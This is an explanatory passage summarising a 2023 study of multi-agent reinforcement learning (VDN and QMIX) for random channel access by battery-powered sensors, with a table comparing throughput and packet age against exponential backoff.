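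In *Learning Random Access Schemes for Massive Machine-Type Communication with MARL*, Jadoon, Pastore and colleagues (2023) considered battery-powered sensors that are too limited to train networks themselves. They preferred VDN and QMIX to methods with a central value network, because that network's input grows with the number of devices. All the devices share one network, and all receive a reward whenever any of them delivers a packet.

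The researchers simulated the devices with and without identity labels and compared both versions with exponential backoff, a standard rule that makes a device less likely to transmit after each collision. Throughput is the number of packets delivered per channel and time slot. Packet age is the average number of slots that packets wait, and it is high when some devices rarely get to transmit.

| Devices and channels | Measure | VDN with labels | VDN without labels | Backoff |
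|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | Throughput | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| | Packet age | 625.7 | 5.5 | 162.2 |
| 16 and 2 | Throughput | 0.54 | 0.386 | 0.372 |
| | Packet age | 1,480.4 | 29.8 | 519.3 |
| 50 and 5 | Throughput | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| | Packet age | 1,561.3 | 44.1 | 1,095.1 |

With labels and eight devices, VDN delivered 51% more packets than backoff, but some devices never got to send anything. The team reward counts only the total, so a policy that silences a few devices can still score well. Without labels, devices with the same history behave alike, which makes access much fairer but prevents them from coordinating which ones stay silent. With 50 devices, throughput without labels was 31% below that of backoff. Labels are impractical when devices keep joining and leaving the network.

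Jadoon and colleagues also compared VDN with QMIX and with recurrent Q-learning without a mixer, using eight devices. With labels, QMIX delivered the most packets, followed by VDN. Without labels, all three methods learned very similar behaviour, so training on a joint value brought little benefit.
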